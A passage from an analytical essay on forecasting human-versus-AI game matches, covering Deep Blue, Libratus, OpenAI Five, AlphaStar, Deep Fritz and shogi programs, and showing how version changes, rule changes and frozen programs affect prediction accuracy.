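The rules also let IBM change Deep Blue during the match. IBM had the same right in 1996 but hardly used it because, as Campbell told Horgan, the team could not test a change thoroughly in so little time. After losing that match, IBM made such changes easier. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, the team could now adjust the evaluation function between games. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, describes a team of programmers and chess experts reprogramming the machine between games.

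Any change to Deep Blue between games made a new version, so Kasparov may have played several versions in one match. This makes early games a weaker guide to later ones, because predicting from them usually assumes that the program's strength stays the same. If the developer can fix a weakness overnight, a loss caused by that weakness is weaker evidence about later games. The team is much less likely to improve the program's overall strength in a day or two, since it has no time to check whether a change has made something else worse.

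A difference in play between two games does not prove that somebody changed the program. Hsu told Horgan that the same program on the same hardware might choose a different move in the same position, because its processors search in parallel and do not always finish in the same order. After losing the second game, Kasparov suggested that humans had chosen some of Deep Blue's moves. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler explanation for the move that troubled him most was that Deep Blue had found a problem with its first choice and spent about 15 minutes, instead of the usual three, looking for a better one.

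### Claudico's defeat

Claudico and Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which two players hold hidden cards and can bet any amount they have. A weaker player can easily win a single hand, so a test of skill needs thousands of hands.

In 2015, Claudico lost about $733,000 in play-money chips over 80,000 hands, or roughly $9 a hand in a game where the forced bets that start each hand were $50 and $100. Net Literacy (2019) says the humans beat Claudico soundly after finding its odd weaknesses, but Live Science calls the match a statistical tie.

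Both descriptions can be right. Suppose the result of a hand has a standard deviation of $1,400, or 14 of the larger forced bets. The error in the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of hands:

standard error = $1,400 / √80,000 ≈ $5 a hand

A loss of $9 is a little less than two standard errors. If the two sides were equally good, one of them would win by at least that much about 6% of the time, just above the 5% cutoff researchers usually use to rule out luck. The humans were probably better, but 80,000 hands were not quite enough to meet that standard.

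The organisers dealt with this in 2017 by playing 120,000 hands, which reduces the error to about $4. They also paired the professionals. Spice explains in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* that one player in each pair received the cards that the computer held against the other, so whenever the computer had good cards at one table, a human had the same cards at the other.

### Whether Libratus was a new version of Claudico

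Live Science treats Claudico, the 2015 program, as an earlier form of Libratus. Net Literacy says that the scientists rewrote its algorithm in a few key areas. Carnegie Mellon renamed the program and called Libratus a two-generation leap from Claudico. Names are a poor guide to how much a program has changed, since Deep Blue kept its name through a major revision of its chips and much work on its evaluation function.

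A forecaster needs to know how much of the old record still applies. Much carried over from Claudico to Libratus. Tuomas Sandholm's group built both programs, the game was the same, and two of the four professionals, Jason Les and Dong Kim, played in both matches. Both programs also aimed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The game has about 10^160 possible situations, so no computer can work out the exact equilibrium.

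Poker programs of Claudico's generation prepared a strategy for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. If a human bet some other amount, the program treated it as the nearest size it knew, which a good player could exploit. Libratus also began with a simplified strategy, but as a hand went on, it calculated a more detailed one for the actual situation, including the exact bet. Sandholm told Live Science that better play at the end of a hand was an important improvement over 2015.

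Claudico's result was therefore still a sensible starting point, but it left a forecaster much less certain than if Libratus had been the same program with more computing time. Les seems to have trusted it even less. He told Spice that he didn't know what to expect, and compared Libratus to someone who had practised poker for years in Antarctica and was only now meeting other players.

Between the matches, programs by Sandholm and his doctoral student Noam Brown won the last two Annual Computer Poker Competitions before the second match. These wins showed that the group was still ahead of other developers but, like DeepMind's internal tests, didn't show how its programs would do against humans.

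### Odds of 4 or 5 to 1 against

Sandholm told Spice that international betting sites were offering odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus when play began on 11 January 2017. Darrow's *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (2017) gives the same range, but Darrow also interviewed Sandholm, who may be the source of both reports. IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?* confirms that the early odds favoured the humans but gives no figures.

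These odds imply a 17% to 20% chance for Libratus, or slightly less after allowing for the bookmakers' profit. If the program had not changed at all, it would still have had about an 8% chance, because Claudico's true level was uncertain and luck would affect the new match. A forecaster could reach 20% by expecting no improvement on average, with a standard deviation of $9 a hand. An even chance required an expected improvement of about $9 a hand.

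It was strange to expect an average improvement of zero from a group that had worked on the problem for almost two years, knew how it had lost, and had since won two competitions. Bettors may have assumed that the professionals would find new weaknesses, as they had in 2015.

Libratus won by $1,766,250, or almost $15 a hand, which is more than three and a half standard errors above zero. Treated as a forecast, the odds had a Brier score of 0.64 to 0.69.

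### How Libratus improved during the match

Libratus also changed during the match. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* says that Libratus computed its strategy on the Bridges supercomputer both before and during the event. Each night, it worked out better responses to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that its stored strategy did not yet cover, so a gap they found one day might be gone the next. This was more systematic than IBM's adjustments to Deep Blue, because Libratus used the same procedure every night and nobody had to diagnose the fault.

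The professionals were adapting too. Brown said they studied and planned together throughout the event, so the nightly changes helped Libratus only if it improved faster than they did.

The score is weak evidence that it did. IBTimes UK reported that Libratus was $159,288 ahead after 23,340 hands, or about $7 a hand. It won almost $17 a hand over the rest of the match. But with a standard deviation of $1,400 a hand, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $10, so luck could easily explain the gap.

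Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change since 2015. The group's programs went from losing $9 a hand with Claudico to winning $15 with Libratus, an improvement of about $24, which is nearly four times its standard error. Two of the opponents were new, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. By comparison, Deep Blue's apparent gain of 180 points was barely larger than its standard error.

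A more precise record of Claudico would hardly have helped the bookmakers, because most of the uncertainty was about how much progress Sandholm and Brown had made since. If Claudico had played a million hands in 2015 and lost at the same rate, the error in its average loss per hand would have fallen from $5 to $1.40. For a forecaster whose estimate of the improvement was zero, with a standard deviation of $9, this would have lowered Libratus's chance of winning only from 20% to 18%.

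## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: a strong record followed by a defeat

Forecasters underestimated Deep Blue and Libratus because earlier versions had lost, but they can also overestimate a program that has just won. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, beat a team of strong players on 5 August 2018 and lost to two professional teams less than three weeks later. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, won all ten of its games against professionals in December 2018 and lost the next one in January 2019. In both cases, the developer changed the rules or the interface after the wins in a way that made the game harder for the program.

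### What OpenAI Five's August win showed

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, normally chosen from a pool of 117. In August 2018, OpenAI Five could play only 18 of them, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. It learned by playing against itself, with 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

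Five's public record was short. An earlier OpenAI program had beaten top professionals in one-against-one games in 2017, but Five had only recently begun to beat amateur teams. OpenAI announced the 5 August match as a test of "whether we have any hope" of reaching the level of top professionals, so the company doesn't seem to have been sure of winning even this match.

All five opponents were in the 99.95th percentile of Dota players, and four had played professionally. One player in 2,000 still ranked above them. Berner and colleagues put the average number of people playing at any moment at between 500,000 and a million, so hundreds of players were better.

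OpenAI (2018) reported that Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each and lost the third. An even game takes about 45 minutes. In the first two games, Five picked its own heroes, using its neural network to estimate its chance of winning with each possible line-up. The estimates for the final line-ups were 95% and 76%. In the third game, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for Five, and the estimate was 3%.

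The heroes alone account for the drop from 95% to 3%, which is more than 1,100 points on the Elo scale. The network learned to make these estimates from games against near copies of itself, so they are presumably the odds for two equally skilled sides. If these estimates were accurate, Five would have won two games and then lost the third 70% of the time even against a human team exactly as good as itself.

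Five was probably better than that, because it won quickly and human observers had thought the first line-ups were about even. But OpenAI's report the next day gave good reason to doubt that Five would do as well with heroes somebody else had picked.

### The losses at The International

Later that month Five lost to two professional teams at The International, Dota's world championship. The first was paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world and already eliminated from the tournament, which won in 51 minutes. The next day a team of Chinese stars won in 45 minutes.

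The table compares these games with the August win and Five's later match against the world champions, OG. Training computation is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

| | 5 August 2018 | The International, August 2018 | 13 April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Former professionals and other strong players | Two professional teams | OG, the world champions |
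| Who chose Five's heroes | Five in two games, the audience in one | A third party | Five, from a pool of 17 |
| Couriers | One for each hero, invulnerable | One for the team, vulnerable | One for the team |
| Training computation | 35 | About 100 | About 800 |
| Result | Won 2–1 | Lost both games | Won 2–0 |

Forecasters had expected Five to win. On Metaculus, 48 people together gave it an 89% chance of winning most of its matches (*Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*), and 39 people gave it a 69% chance of winning the first (*Will OpenAI Five win the first of its DotA 2 matches*). The Brier scores were 0.79 and 0.48, respectively. BrainStation's *OpenAI Takes On Esports Pros This Week in Vancouver* (2018) predicted that the bots would "most likely crush the competition".

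The two crowd forecasts are hard to reconcile. BrainStation listed matches on three days, so a majority meant at least two wins. If Five had a 69% chance in each of three independent games, it would win a majority only 77% of the time. Metaculus called the question about the opening match "short-fuse", so its forecasters may have known more about the new conditions.

Even the August record didn't support 89%. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior and counts the 2–1 result gives Five a 60% chance of winning the next game and a 63% chance of winning at least two of the next three. Leaving out the third game as unfair raises these to 75% and 80%. These figures assume the same opponents and rules, but Five was about to face better players under rules that suited it less.

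WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* says that the third party chose line-ups meant to give both teams an even chance. This removed any advantage Five had gained by choosing its own heroes. If its network's estimate of a 76% chance of winning the second August game was right, the change to balanced line-ups alone would have lowered Five's effective rating by about 200 points compared with that game, and by about 500 compared with the first.

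The other rule change concerned couriers, units that carry items to the heroes. On 5 August each hero had its own invulnerable courier. These couriers kept bringing healing items, so Five's heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI says this led Five to develop its constant pressure on the enemy's base. At The International the whole team shared one courier, a rule Five had trained with for only six days.

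OpenAI expected the change to weaken Five temporarily, but did not believe it had caused the losses. It thought Five needed more training and fewer bugs. OpenAI knew the program far better than outsiders did, but the opponents, heroes and couriers had all changed together, so no one could tell from two games how much each change mattered. OpenAI also described the games as close, and if they were, even a modest handicap could have decided them.

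The professionals also found weaknesses in Five. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both teams spent some time trapping Five's heroes in situations they could not escape. Five's opponents on 5 August had much less time to find such weaknesses because the first two games ended so quickly.

OpenAI's later figures imply that by The International, Five had used nearly three times as much training computation as it had by 5 August. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, an increase of that size would have raised a program's rating by roughly 180 to 230 points. If Dota is at all similar, Five became stronger in those three weeks but still lost, because the added difficulty of its opponents and the rules outweighed its improvement.

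### The match against the world champions

OpenAI kept training the same model for another eight months. For the match against OG, OpenAI announced rules similar to those at The International, so this time the model didn't have to learn a new courier rule.

Five's public record against professional teams was two losses. With a uniform prior, that record gives a 20% chance of winning a best-of-three match, before any allowance for the eight months. But on the day of the match, gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, noted that OpenAI had revealed 2–0 wins over three other professional teams, in games that outsiders hadn't seen. With the same prior, six straight wins give a 93% chance of winning the match.

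Neither figure is a good forecast by itself. The 20% describes a version that was eight months old, and the 93% describes opponents weaker than OG. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, his speech before the first game, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that OG was "on another level" from the other teams Five had played and that he didn't know what would happen. But he also mentioned that Five had beaten good professionals privately, which should have raised an outsider's forecast considerably.

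Expectations before the match were mixed. One participant in gwern's forum thread gave Five "good odds", expecting it to do much better than at The International under similar limits on heroes. Five won 2–0. Glaze (2019) reported in *AI program beats Dota 2 World Champions* that many fans, players and analysts had not expected this result.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to one major change, training with eight times as much computation. It reported that the new version beat the one from The International in 99.9% of games, which corresponds to a gain of 1,200 rating points. Based on the Hex results, one would expect that increase in computation to add only 360 to 450 points.

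Much of the difference may come from OpenAI's test, in which the two versions played each other on the latest release of the game. That release had rules the old version had never trained on. OpenAI pointed out this bias and said it had no other way to compare versions trained on different releases. The 99.9% figure therefore reflects both Five's improvement and the old version's difficulty with unfamiliar rules.

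Five could also choose its own heroes again. By gwern's account, its network estimated Five's chances of winning after hero selection at about 70% in the first game and 60% in the second. If those estimates were right for evenly matched teams, a Five no better than OG would have won 2–0 about 42% of the time. The private wins are therefore important evidence. With them, Five had won eight games in a row, which a team with a 69% chance in each game would do only one time in twenty.

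OG may not have been at its best either. Another member of the thread argued that professionals, who normally choose from the whole pool of heroes, had little reason to practise with only 17. The same person thought OG had joked too much during the games to be taking them seriously, and had played worse than at its last major tournament.

OpenAI then opened Five to the public for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though they counted 3,140 games that humans abandoned as wins. Leaving those out lowers the figure only to 99.0%. Most of these opponents must have been far weaker than OG, so the win rate is weak evidence of Five's strength against champions. But only 29 of 3,193 teams beat Five even once, which shows that its remaining weaknesses were hard to find.

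### AlphaStar's ten wins

In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army in real time, playing as one of three races. AlphaStar played only as the Protoss, against other Protoss players, on one map. It beat its first professional opponent, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. TLO had felt confident of winning, according to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).

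TLO specialises in a different race, the Zerg. He told Synced (2019) that he had practised about a hundred games as Protoss and was "not pro level" with it. A week after beating TLO, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, also 5–0. This win was much better evidence, because DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

DeepMind did not reveal these results until a broadcast on 24 January 2019 (Newcomb, 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*). On the same broadcast, MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar live. Viewers in a thread kept by gwern learned about the live game only during the show, so outsiders had only a few hours to forecast it from the record.

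The announcement settled an older forecast by Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning researcher, who had bet three years earlier that AI would not be able to compete with StarCraft II professionals by 2021. In a tweet that Packt Hub reprinted, he conceded that he had lost "pretty badly". He had underestimated the pace of progress, but his mistake did not mean that AlphaStar was certain to win its next game.

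The simplest estimate for that game uses only the ten wins. With a uniform prior, as in the AlphaGo example, the density for AlphaStar's chance p of winning a game becomes 11p¹⁰, and the chance of another win is:

∫₀¹ 11p¹⁰ · p dp = 11/12 ≈ 92%

In general, after n wins in n games, the estimate for the next game is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the forecaster counts only the five games against MaNa, the estimate is 6/7, or 86%.

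Both figures apply only if the version, the rules and the opponent stay the same. In December, even the version changed, because DeepMind had trained a large group of competing programs, which it called a league, and used a different one in each game. The ten wins therefore measure the average strength of these programs. Changing programs between games also made it hard for the human players to learn how any one program played.

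The January version differed from all ten in a more important way. The December versions could see every visible unit on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera and sees only part of the map in detail. DeepMind gave the January version the same restriction, so it had to choose where to look and could act only on what was in view, and MaNa beat it. One member of a StarCraft forum proposed a more accurate headline in the discussion *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), listing the record as 10–0 with the old interface and 0–1 with the camera interface.

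### A weaker version, a better-prepared human or luck

Luck alone could explain the loss. Even if nothing relevant had changed, the 11/12 estimate would give MaNa a one in twelve chance of winning. Ten straight wins are also consistent with a lower win rate. A program with a 74% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row 5% of the time, and MaNa would beat it in about one game in four.

But before the game, there were reasons to expect a change. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance that the December record still applied, which would give AlphaStar a 92% chance of winning, and a 50% chance that the two sides were now even. The forecast would have been a 71% chance of an AlphaStar win. MaNa's win is six times as likely if the sides were even than if the December record still applied, so it raises the probability that they were even from 50% to 86%. It does not show whether AlphaStar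 had become weaker or MaNa had become better at playing it, because both would make a win for MaNa more likely.

DeepMind had trained the camera version for seven days, half as long as it had run the league for the December matches. The shorter training may have mattered less because the new version could train against the strong opponents that the league had already produced. DeepMind called the camera version "almost as strong" as a version with the old interface and rated it above 7000 on an internal scale. The version that beat MaNa in December was at nearly 7000 on the chart of the league's training.

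DeepMind concluded from these ratings that AlphaStar had won in December because it made better decisions, not because of the old interface. The ratings did not fully support this conclusion, because they came from games between versions of AlphaStar and were as uncertain a guide to games against humans as DeepMind's internal tests of AlphaGo had been.

The games suggest that the interface mattered. In December, AlphaStar beat an army built around MaNa's Immortals by attacking from different sides at once with three groups of Stalkers, lighter units that Immortals normally defeat. This would be much harder for a player who has to move a camera between three fights. In January, AlphaStar again relied on Stalkers, but MaNa's Immortals beat them.

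MaNa also had five weeks to think about his defeats. He said afterwards that in the first match he had feared an early attack in every game, defended too much and neglected his economy. He had not realised that AlphaStar never committed everything to one attack. He said its main weakness was a tendency not to move on to more advanced units. In the live game he scouted carefully, built the army that Stalkers are worst against, and copied AlphaStar's habit of building more workers than human players usually do.

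The turning point came when MaNa repeatedly flew a few units into AlphaStar's base in a transport called a warp prism, and it had little to do with the camera. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, then sent it out again when the prism left. This gave MaNa time to build his own army. Some viewers pointed out that AlphaStar clearly saw the attacks but reacted badly. In *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one member thought the warp prism was the most likely cause of the loss, but also listed the camera, MaNa's better information and a weaker program. Another researcher quoted by Packt Hub had a "gut feeling" that the camera was not the main reason.

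The warp prism attack leaves open whether the new version was weaker. A December version might have reacted just as badly to the same attack, in which case MaNa won by finding a weakness that was already there. Or the new version might have been worse at defending against such attacks because it had trained for less time. Silver, who also worked on AlphaStar, said MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to say whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or the different training opponents.

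Two further matches would have helped separate these explanations. If MaNa had played the December versions again, any improvement in his results would have come from his preparation or luck. If the camera version had played a professional of similar strength who was new to AlphaStar, MaNa's experience could not have affected the result. Each match would have needed more than one game.

In October, DeepMind (2019) announced a version that used a camera, had stricter limits on how fast it could act, and had reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league. So AlphaStar could play very well with a camera once it had trained for longer. But we cannot tell from this result how much the camera had weakened the January version, or whether the October version would have beaten MaNa.

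### Allowing for a change in the rules

Most of the improvements in earlier matches came from developers trying to make their programs stronger. OpenAI and DeepMind were also trying to make their programs play more like humans, so they removed the extra couriers and the view of the whole map. Such changes can make the unknown improvement negative even when training goes well. The paper on the October version, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explains that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game".

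The time a program has had to adapt to a change doesn't reliably predict how much the change will hurt it. Five lost after six days of training with a single courier, and AlphaStar's camera version lost after seven days of training. But Five beat OG eight days after OpenAI moved it to a new release of Dota 2. The courier change probably mattered more than the new release because Five's whole style of attack had developed around the old courier rule. A forecaster should ask how the program had been winning and whether the new rules still allow it.

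A rule change can also do lasting harm to a program's play. To avoid restarting training each time the rules or the program's design changed, OpenAI transferred what the old network had learned to a new one, using a method it called surgery. It did this more than twenty times in ten months. After the OG match, Berner and colleagues trained a new version from scratch under the final rules. The new version used about a fifth as much computation and won more than 98% of its games against the version that had defeated OG. That corresponds to a lead of about 680 rating points, although nobody knows how much of the lead would carry over to games against humans.

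A forecaster can account for a rule change by estimating its effect separately from the effect of training. Suppose AlphaStar's 11/12 chance in December meant a lead of 417 rating points over MaNa. Suppose also that the forecaster expected further training to add 100 points, with a standard deviation of 100, and the camera rule to subtract 200, with a standard deviation of 200. The expected lead would then be 317 points, with a combined standard deviation of about 224. Averaging over the possible leads gives AlphaStar an 80% chance of winning the live game. If MaNa's preparation reduced the expected lead by another 100 points, that chance would fall to about 72%.

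## Matches played against a program fixed in advance

Organisers can prevent most of the unknown improvement in a program before a match by requiring a version frozen in advance. Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, played two matches under this rule against the German program Deep Fritz, and Japanese professionals played a longer series at shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Anyone with a copy of the frozen version can measure its strength before the match. But the human opponent usually has a copy too and can search it for weaknesses, so freezing a program affects the human's chances as well as the quality of the forecasts.

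### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Kramnik and Deep Fritz tied their first match 4–4 in Bahrain in October 2002. The developers had frozen the program beforehand, and Kramnik had practised against a copy for several months. He led 2.5–0.5 after three games, according to the match-day report *kramnik deep fritz starts today*. He won two of those games by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that the program could not search far enough ahead to see. Deep Fritz then scored 3.5 points from the last five games. Kramnik blundered in the fifth game and lost the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, a risky way to play a computer.

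If the developers had been allowed to change the program between games, as IBM was in 1997, many people would have credited this recovery to an overnight improvement. Because the program was frozen, Kramnik's play and luck are more likely explanations. A forecaster who knows exactly which program will play still has to estimate how well the human will play.

ChessBase's *New chess duel Man vs Machine* (March 2006) announced a second match between Kramnik and Deep Fritz, to be played over six games in Bonn that November. Kramnik would receive a million dollars if he won. Before play began, Chess Daily News' *Vladimir Kramnik VS Deep Fritz* predicted another tie, 3–3, because Kramnik could find openings that led easily to drawn endgames. A reader replied that Fritz would win 4–2.

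A second tie was a plausible forecast only if Kramnik's preparation or the special rules offset four years of progress in computer chess. At the long-run pace of 43 to 58 rating points a year, a program would gain about 170 to 230 points in that time. A 200-point lead over Kramnik would give Deep Fritz an expected score of about 4.5 out of 6. More recently, computers had beaten a team of leading grandmasters 8.5–3.5 in Bilbao in 2004, which implies a lead of about 155 points. Deep Fritz had the best individual score.

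ChessPro's *Match Rules* gives the terms for the 2006 match between Kramnik and Deep Fritz. ChessBase, the company behind the program, had to supply the final version to Kramnik and the arbiter by 1 October, eight weeks before the first game. After that it could only fix bugs, and had to notify them of each change in writing and demonstrate the effect on a test position. It also had to disclose the hardware by the same date and install the program on Kramnik's training machine if he asked. During the match, his team could copy the engine, the part of the program that chooses moves by calculation, directly from the tournament computer.

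The opening book, the program's store of prepared moves, could change between games. The developers could extend the line played in the latest game by up to five moves for each side and change which stored lines the program preferred. The arbiter entered these changes himself and checked the book after each game. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* describes a "special concession" that let Kramnik see the book on a screen during play, including the moves the team had prepared for him.

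Readers of Chess Daily News noticed a problem with this kind of access. If a program always chooses the same move in the same position, the human can find a win at home, memorise it and repeat it in the match. To prevent this, the rules let the developers keep one setting secret from Kramnik, the size of the hash table. This is the memory where the program stores positions it has already examined. Changing its size makes the program's moves slightly unpredictable but, according to the rules, doesn't affect its style. The arbiter knew the size, so he could still reproduce the program's calculations.

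FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) confirms that Deep Fritz won 4–2. Kramnik drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking checkmate on the next move. A draw in that game would have made the score 3.5–2.5, but practice against a copy of the program cannot rule out such a blunder.

The 2006 score implies that Deep Fritz was about 120 points stronger than Kramnik, while the 2002 score implies that they were equal. If half of all games are draws, the standard error of that 120-point change is about 130 points, so the two results cannot show how much the program improved. A direct match between the 2002 and 2006 versions could have measured the change far more precisely, at least for play against another program.

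### Shogi professionals and the Den-o-sen

In shogi, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which makes the game harder for a computer to search than chess. In 2007, Akira Watanabe, who held one of the top titles, beat a program called Bonanza. He had prepared by studying its old games, but the program and its computer had improved since then, and he said afterwards that he could have lost. The old games had misled him about the program's strength, as an earlier version's record misleads forecasters.

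The Den-o-sen, a series of matches between professionals and programs, began in 2012. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(6)* (Takizawa, 2020) lists the results.

| Year | Professionals' wins and losses | Hours for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0–1 | 3 |
| 2013 | 1–3, with one draw | 4 |
| 2014 | 1–4 | 5 |
| 2015 | 3–2 | 5 |
| 2016 | 0–2 | 8 |
| 2017 | 0–2 | 5 |

In 2012 the human player was Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion and president of the Japan Shogi Association. His opponent was the program Bonkras, and its developer gave him a computer with it installed, on which he played many practice games. Bonkras was based on another program, Bonanza, whose author told Yonenaga that programs based on it behaved strangely after an odd king move at the start. Yonenaga played that move in the match and, Takizawa writes, seemed to be containing the program's attack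 for a while, but he lost.

Yonenaga's practice copy also differed slightly from the version he played, because Bonkras ran on six server blades in the match. If only the code had been frozen, the improvement from the hardware would still have been unknown.

In 2013, five professionals played the top five programs from the previous year's computer championship. The matches took place ten or eleven months after the championship, and the rules did not require developers to freeze their programs or lend them out. Hiroyuki Miura, who lost to GPS Shogi, said he would have prepared with more urgency if he had known how strong it was.

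For 2014, the organisers chose the programs in a preliminary tournament in early November, banned any changes after that and let the professionals train against the programs until the matches in March and April. They also limited each program to one six-core processor, whereas GPS Shogi had run on 667 computers a year earlier.

The professionals did slightly worse in 2014 than in 2013, despite having the copies and facing much smaller machines. Ponanza examined about 30 million positions a second in 2013 and 3 million in 2014, but won both times. Newborn used a rule of thumb for Deep Blue of 60 rating points for each doubling of speed, by which such a slowdown would lower a chess program's rating by about 200 points. Either the programs had improved enough in a year to make up for the restrictions, or the professionals were unlucky or less suited to their opponents.

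In 2015, the professionals won three games out of five. This is weak evidence that they had learned how to use their practice copies, because the sample is tiny. If they had a 40% chance of winning each game in both years, they would still win at least two more games in the second year about one time in six. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored 30% in 2013 and 40% over 2014 and 2015 together, a difference of 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 26.

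The time limits changed as well. In *人工知能について思うこと*, a lecture on artificial intelligence, the professional Kazuki Kimura (木村) explains that the organisers chose five hours for the 2017 match to suit the human, because three was a little short and six would be tiring. The reigning Meijin, holder of shogi's oldest title, still lost both games.

A rematch against an unchanged program is a better test of whether practice helps the human player. Kōhei Funae lost to the program Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version on 31 December, so his improvement came from preparation or luck. Tatsuya Sugai lost to Shueso again in July 2014, four months after his first loss, in a game that lasted nearly twenty hours.

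### A correction and a trap

People may disagree about what counts as a change even when a freeze is in place. Shinya Satō was practising against YaneuraOu for his 2014 game when its developer, Motohiro Isozaki, submitted a corrected version after the deadline. The organisers accepted it as a bug fix, but the new version seemed to play better. After protests, they went back to the version Satō had practised against, and he lost to it.

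Kramnik's contract might have led to the same dispute. It let ChessBase fix bugs, including "obvious positional errors", and fixing those would make the program stronger. ChessBase had to provide a test position, which would show that the fix worked there but not how it affected the rest of the program's play. A better check is to play the corrected version against the old one. If few games are drawn, a 400-game match would measure the change to within about 35 rating points, enough to expose a large improvement presented as a repair.

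A freeze can also prevent a developer from fixing a publicly known weakness. In the last game of the 2015 series, with the score at 2–2, Chikara Akutsu played AWAKE, a program by Ryōichi Kose. A few weeks earlier, an amateur had beaten AWAKE at a public event by inducing it to drop a bishop deep in his territory, where he could eventually trap the piece. Akutsu set the same trap, and it worked. Kose resigned after only 21 moves, counting both sides, and objected to a professional winning with a trick that an amateur had already used.

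Three weeks later, AWAKE finished third of 39 entrants in the world computer championship, as Takizawa records. Its results against other programs gave little sign of the weakness, because those programs did not try to set that trap.

Akutsu's win still counted in full for anyone forecasting the match. Suppose a forecaster gave him a 30% chance in a normal game, a 60% chance of trying the trap and an 80% chance of winning if he did. The forecast would then be 60%:

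(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60

These percentages are invented, but the amateur's win was public, and it could have doubled the forecast without changing anyone's view of how well AWAKE played in general.

### Better forecasts and better opponents

The AlphaGo example shows how much a frozen copy could help a forecaster. With a total uncertainty of 300 rating points, AlphaGo had a 30% chance of beating Lee Sedol. If forecasters could have tested the March version themselves, the remaining uncertainty would have been 100 points for how well its strength carried over to humans and 100 for Lee's form. Their forecast would have risen to about 86% if they had measured a gain of 595 points, or fallen to about 3% if they had found no gain. Averaged over the gains they might have found, their expected Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.12.

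None of that requires Lee to play better. Suppose Lee also had the copy and gained 100 points from practising against it. AlphaGo's chance after a measured gain of 595 points would then be about 72% instead of 86%. MaNa had only his five losses to AlphaStar to learn from before he beat a new version, but a player with a copy can try the same idea hundreds of times.

If professionals win more Den-o-sen games after receiving copies of the programs, practice may have helped them, though the results also reflect changes in the programs, hardware, players and time limits. The results don't show whether access to copies helped forecasters. To measure that, somebody would have to compare the Brier scores of forecasters who had tested the frozen version with those of forecasters who had not. Organisers could also lend copies to forecasters but not to the player, which would improve the forecasts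 without helping the player prepare.

Developers have reasonable objections to freezing. The shogi programs of 2014 had been frozen for more than four months when they played, so they were weaker than the versions their developers could have entered. That is nearly as long as AlphaGo had to improve between its matches against Fan and Lee. Freezing can also favor the human, who can prepare until the last day for an opponent that cannot adapt.

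Kramnik had other advantages besides facing a frozen program. He could adjourn a long game and analyse it overnight, and the operator had to tell him when the program's endgame database showed that a position was a win or a draw. Some readers of Chess Daily News thought the rules were meant to keep Kramnik from losing 6–0, while others thought they were fair compensation for the computer's memory and stamina.

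These objections matter less to a forecaster, who can allow for an old program or a well-prepared opponent if the announcement mentions them. The developer's choice of rules may also help with the forecast. A company that grants many concessions may expect to win easily, although it may just want a closer, more exciting match.

### What an announcement should disclose

The 2006 rules provided much of the information a forecaster needs, but mostly to Kramnik and the arbiter.

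| Detail | Why a forecaster needs it | What the 2006 rules provided |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze date and permitted changes | To know whether tests still apply | 1 October, then bug fixes, with notice to Kramnik and the arbiter |
| Hardware and settings | To test the same version | Hardware to Kramnik and the organiser, hash size only to the arbiter |
| Who has a copy, and for how long | To estimate the effect of practice | Kramnik and the arbiter, for eight weeks |
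| Complete test results | To estimate the new version's strength | No requirement |
| Help during play | To adjust the human's chances | Opening-book display, endgame notices and adjournments |
| Number of games and time limits | To convert ratings into a match probability | Six games, with two hours each for the first 40 moves |

One reader of the published rules asked whether Deep Fritz would run on a pocket computer or a large cluster. The rules required ChessBase to tell Kramnik, but not the public. Another reader pointed out that the match used an ordinary PC and software that anyone could buy, so outsiders could at least try something close to Kramnik's opponent.

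A developer that won't release its program could let an independent tester play it against a fixed set of opponents and publish every result. The opponents should include the version with the public record, to measure the improvement, and strong humans, to check how much of that improvement carries over to games against people. The developer should commit to publishing before it knows the results, or outsiders will see only the favorable ones.

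The number of test games matters too. Kasparov asked to see ten games before another match with Deep Blue. Ten games between evenly matched players would give an estimate of their rating difference with a standard error of roughly 80 to 110 points, depending on how many were drawn. An error of that size could make an even six-game match look as if it had a clear favourite.

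## The Mathematical Olympiad and AtCoder: public models and unreleased ones

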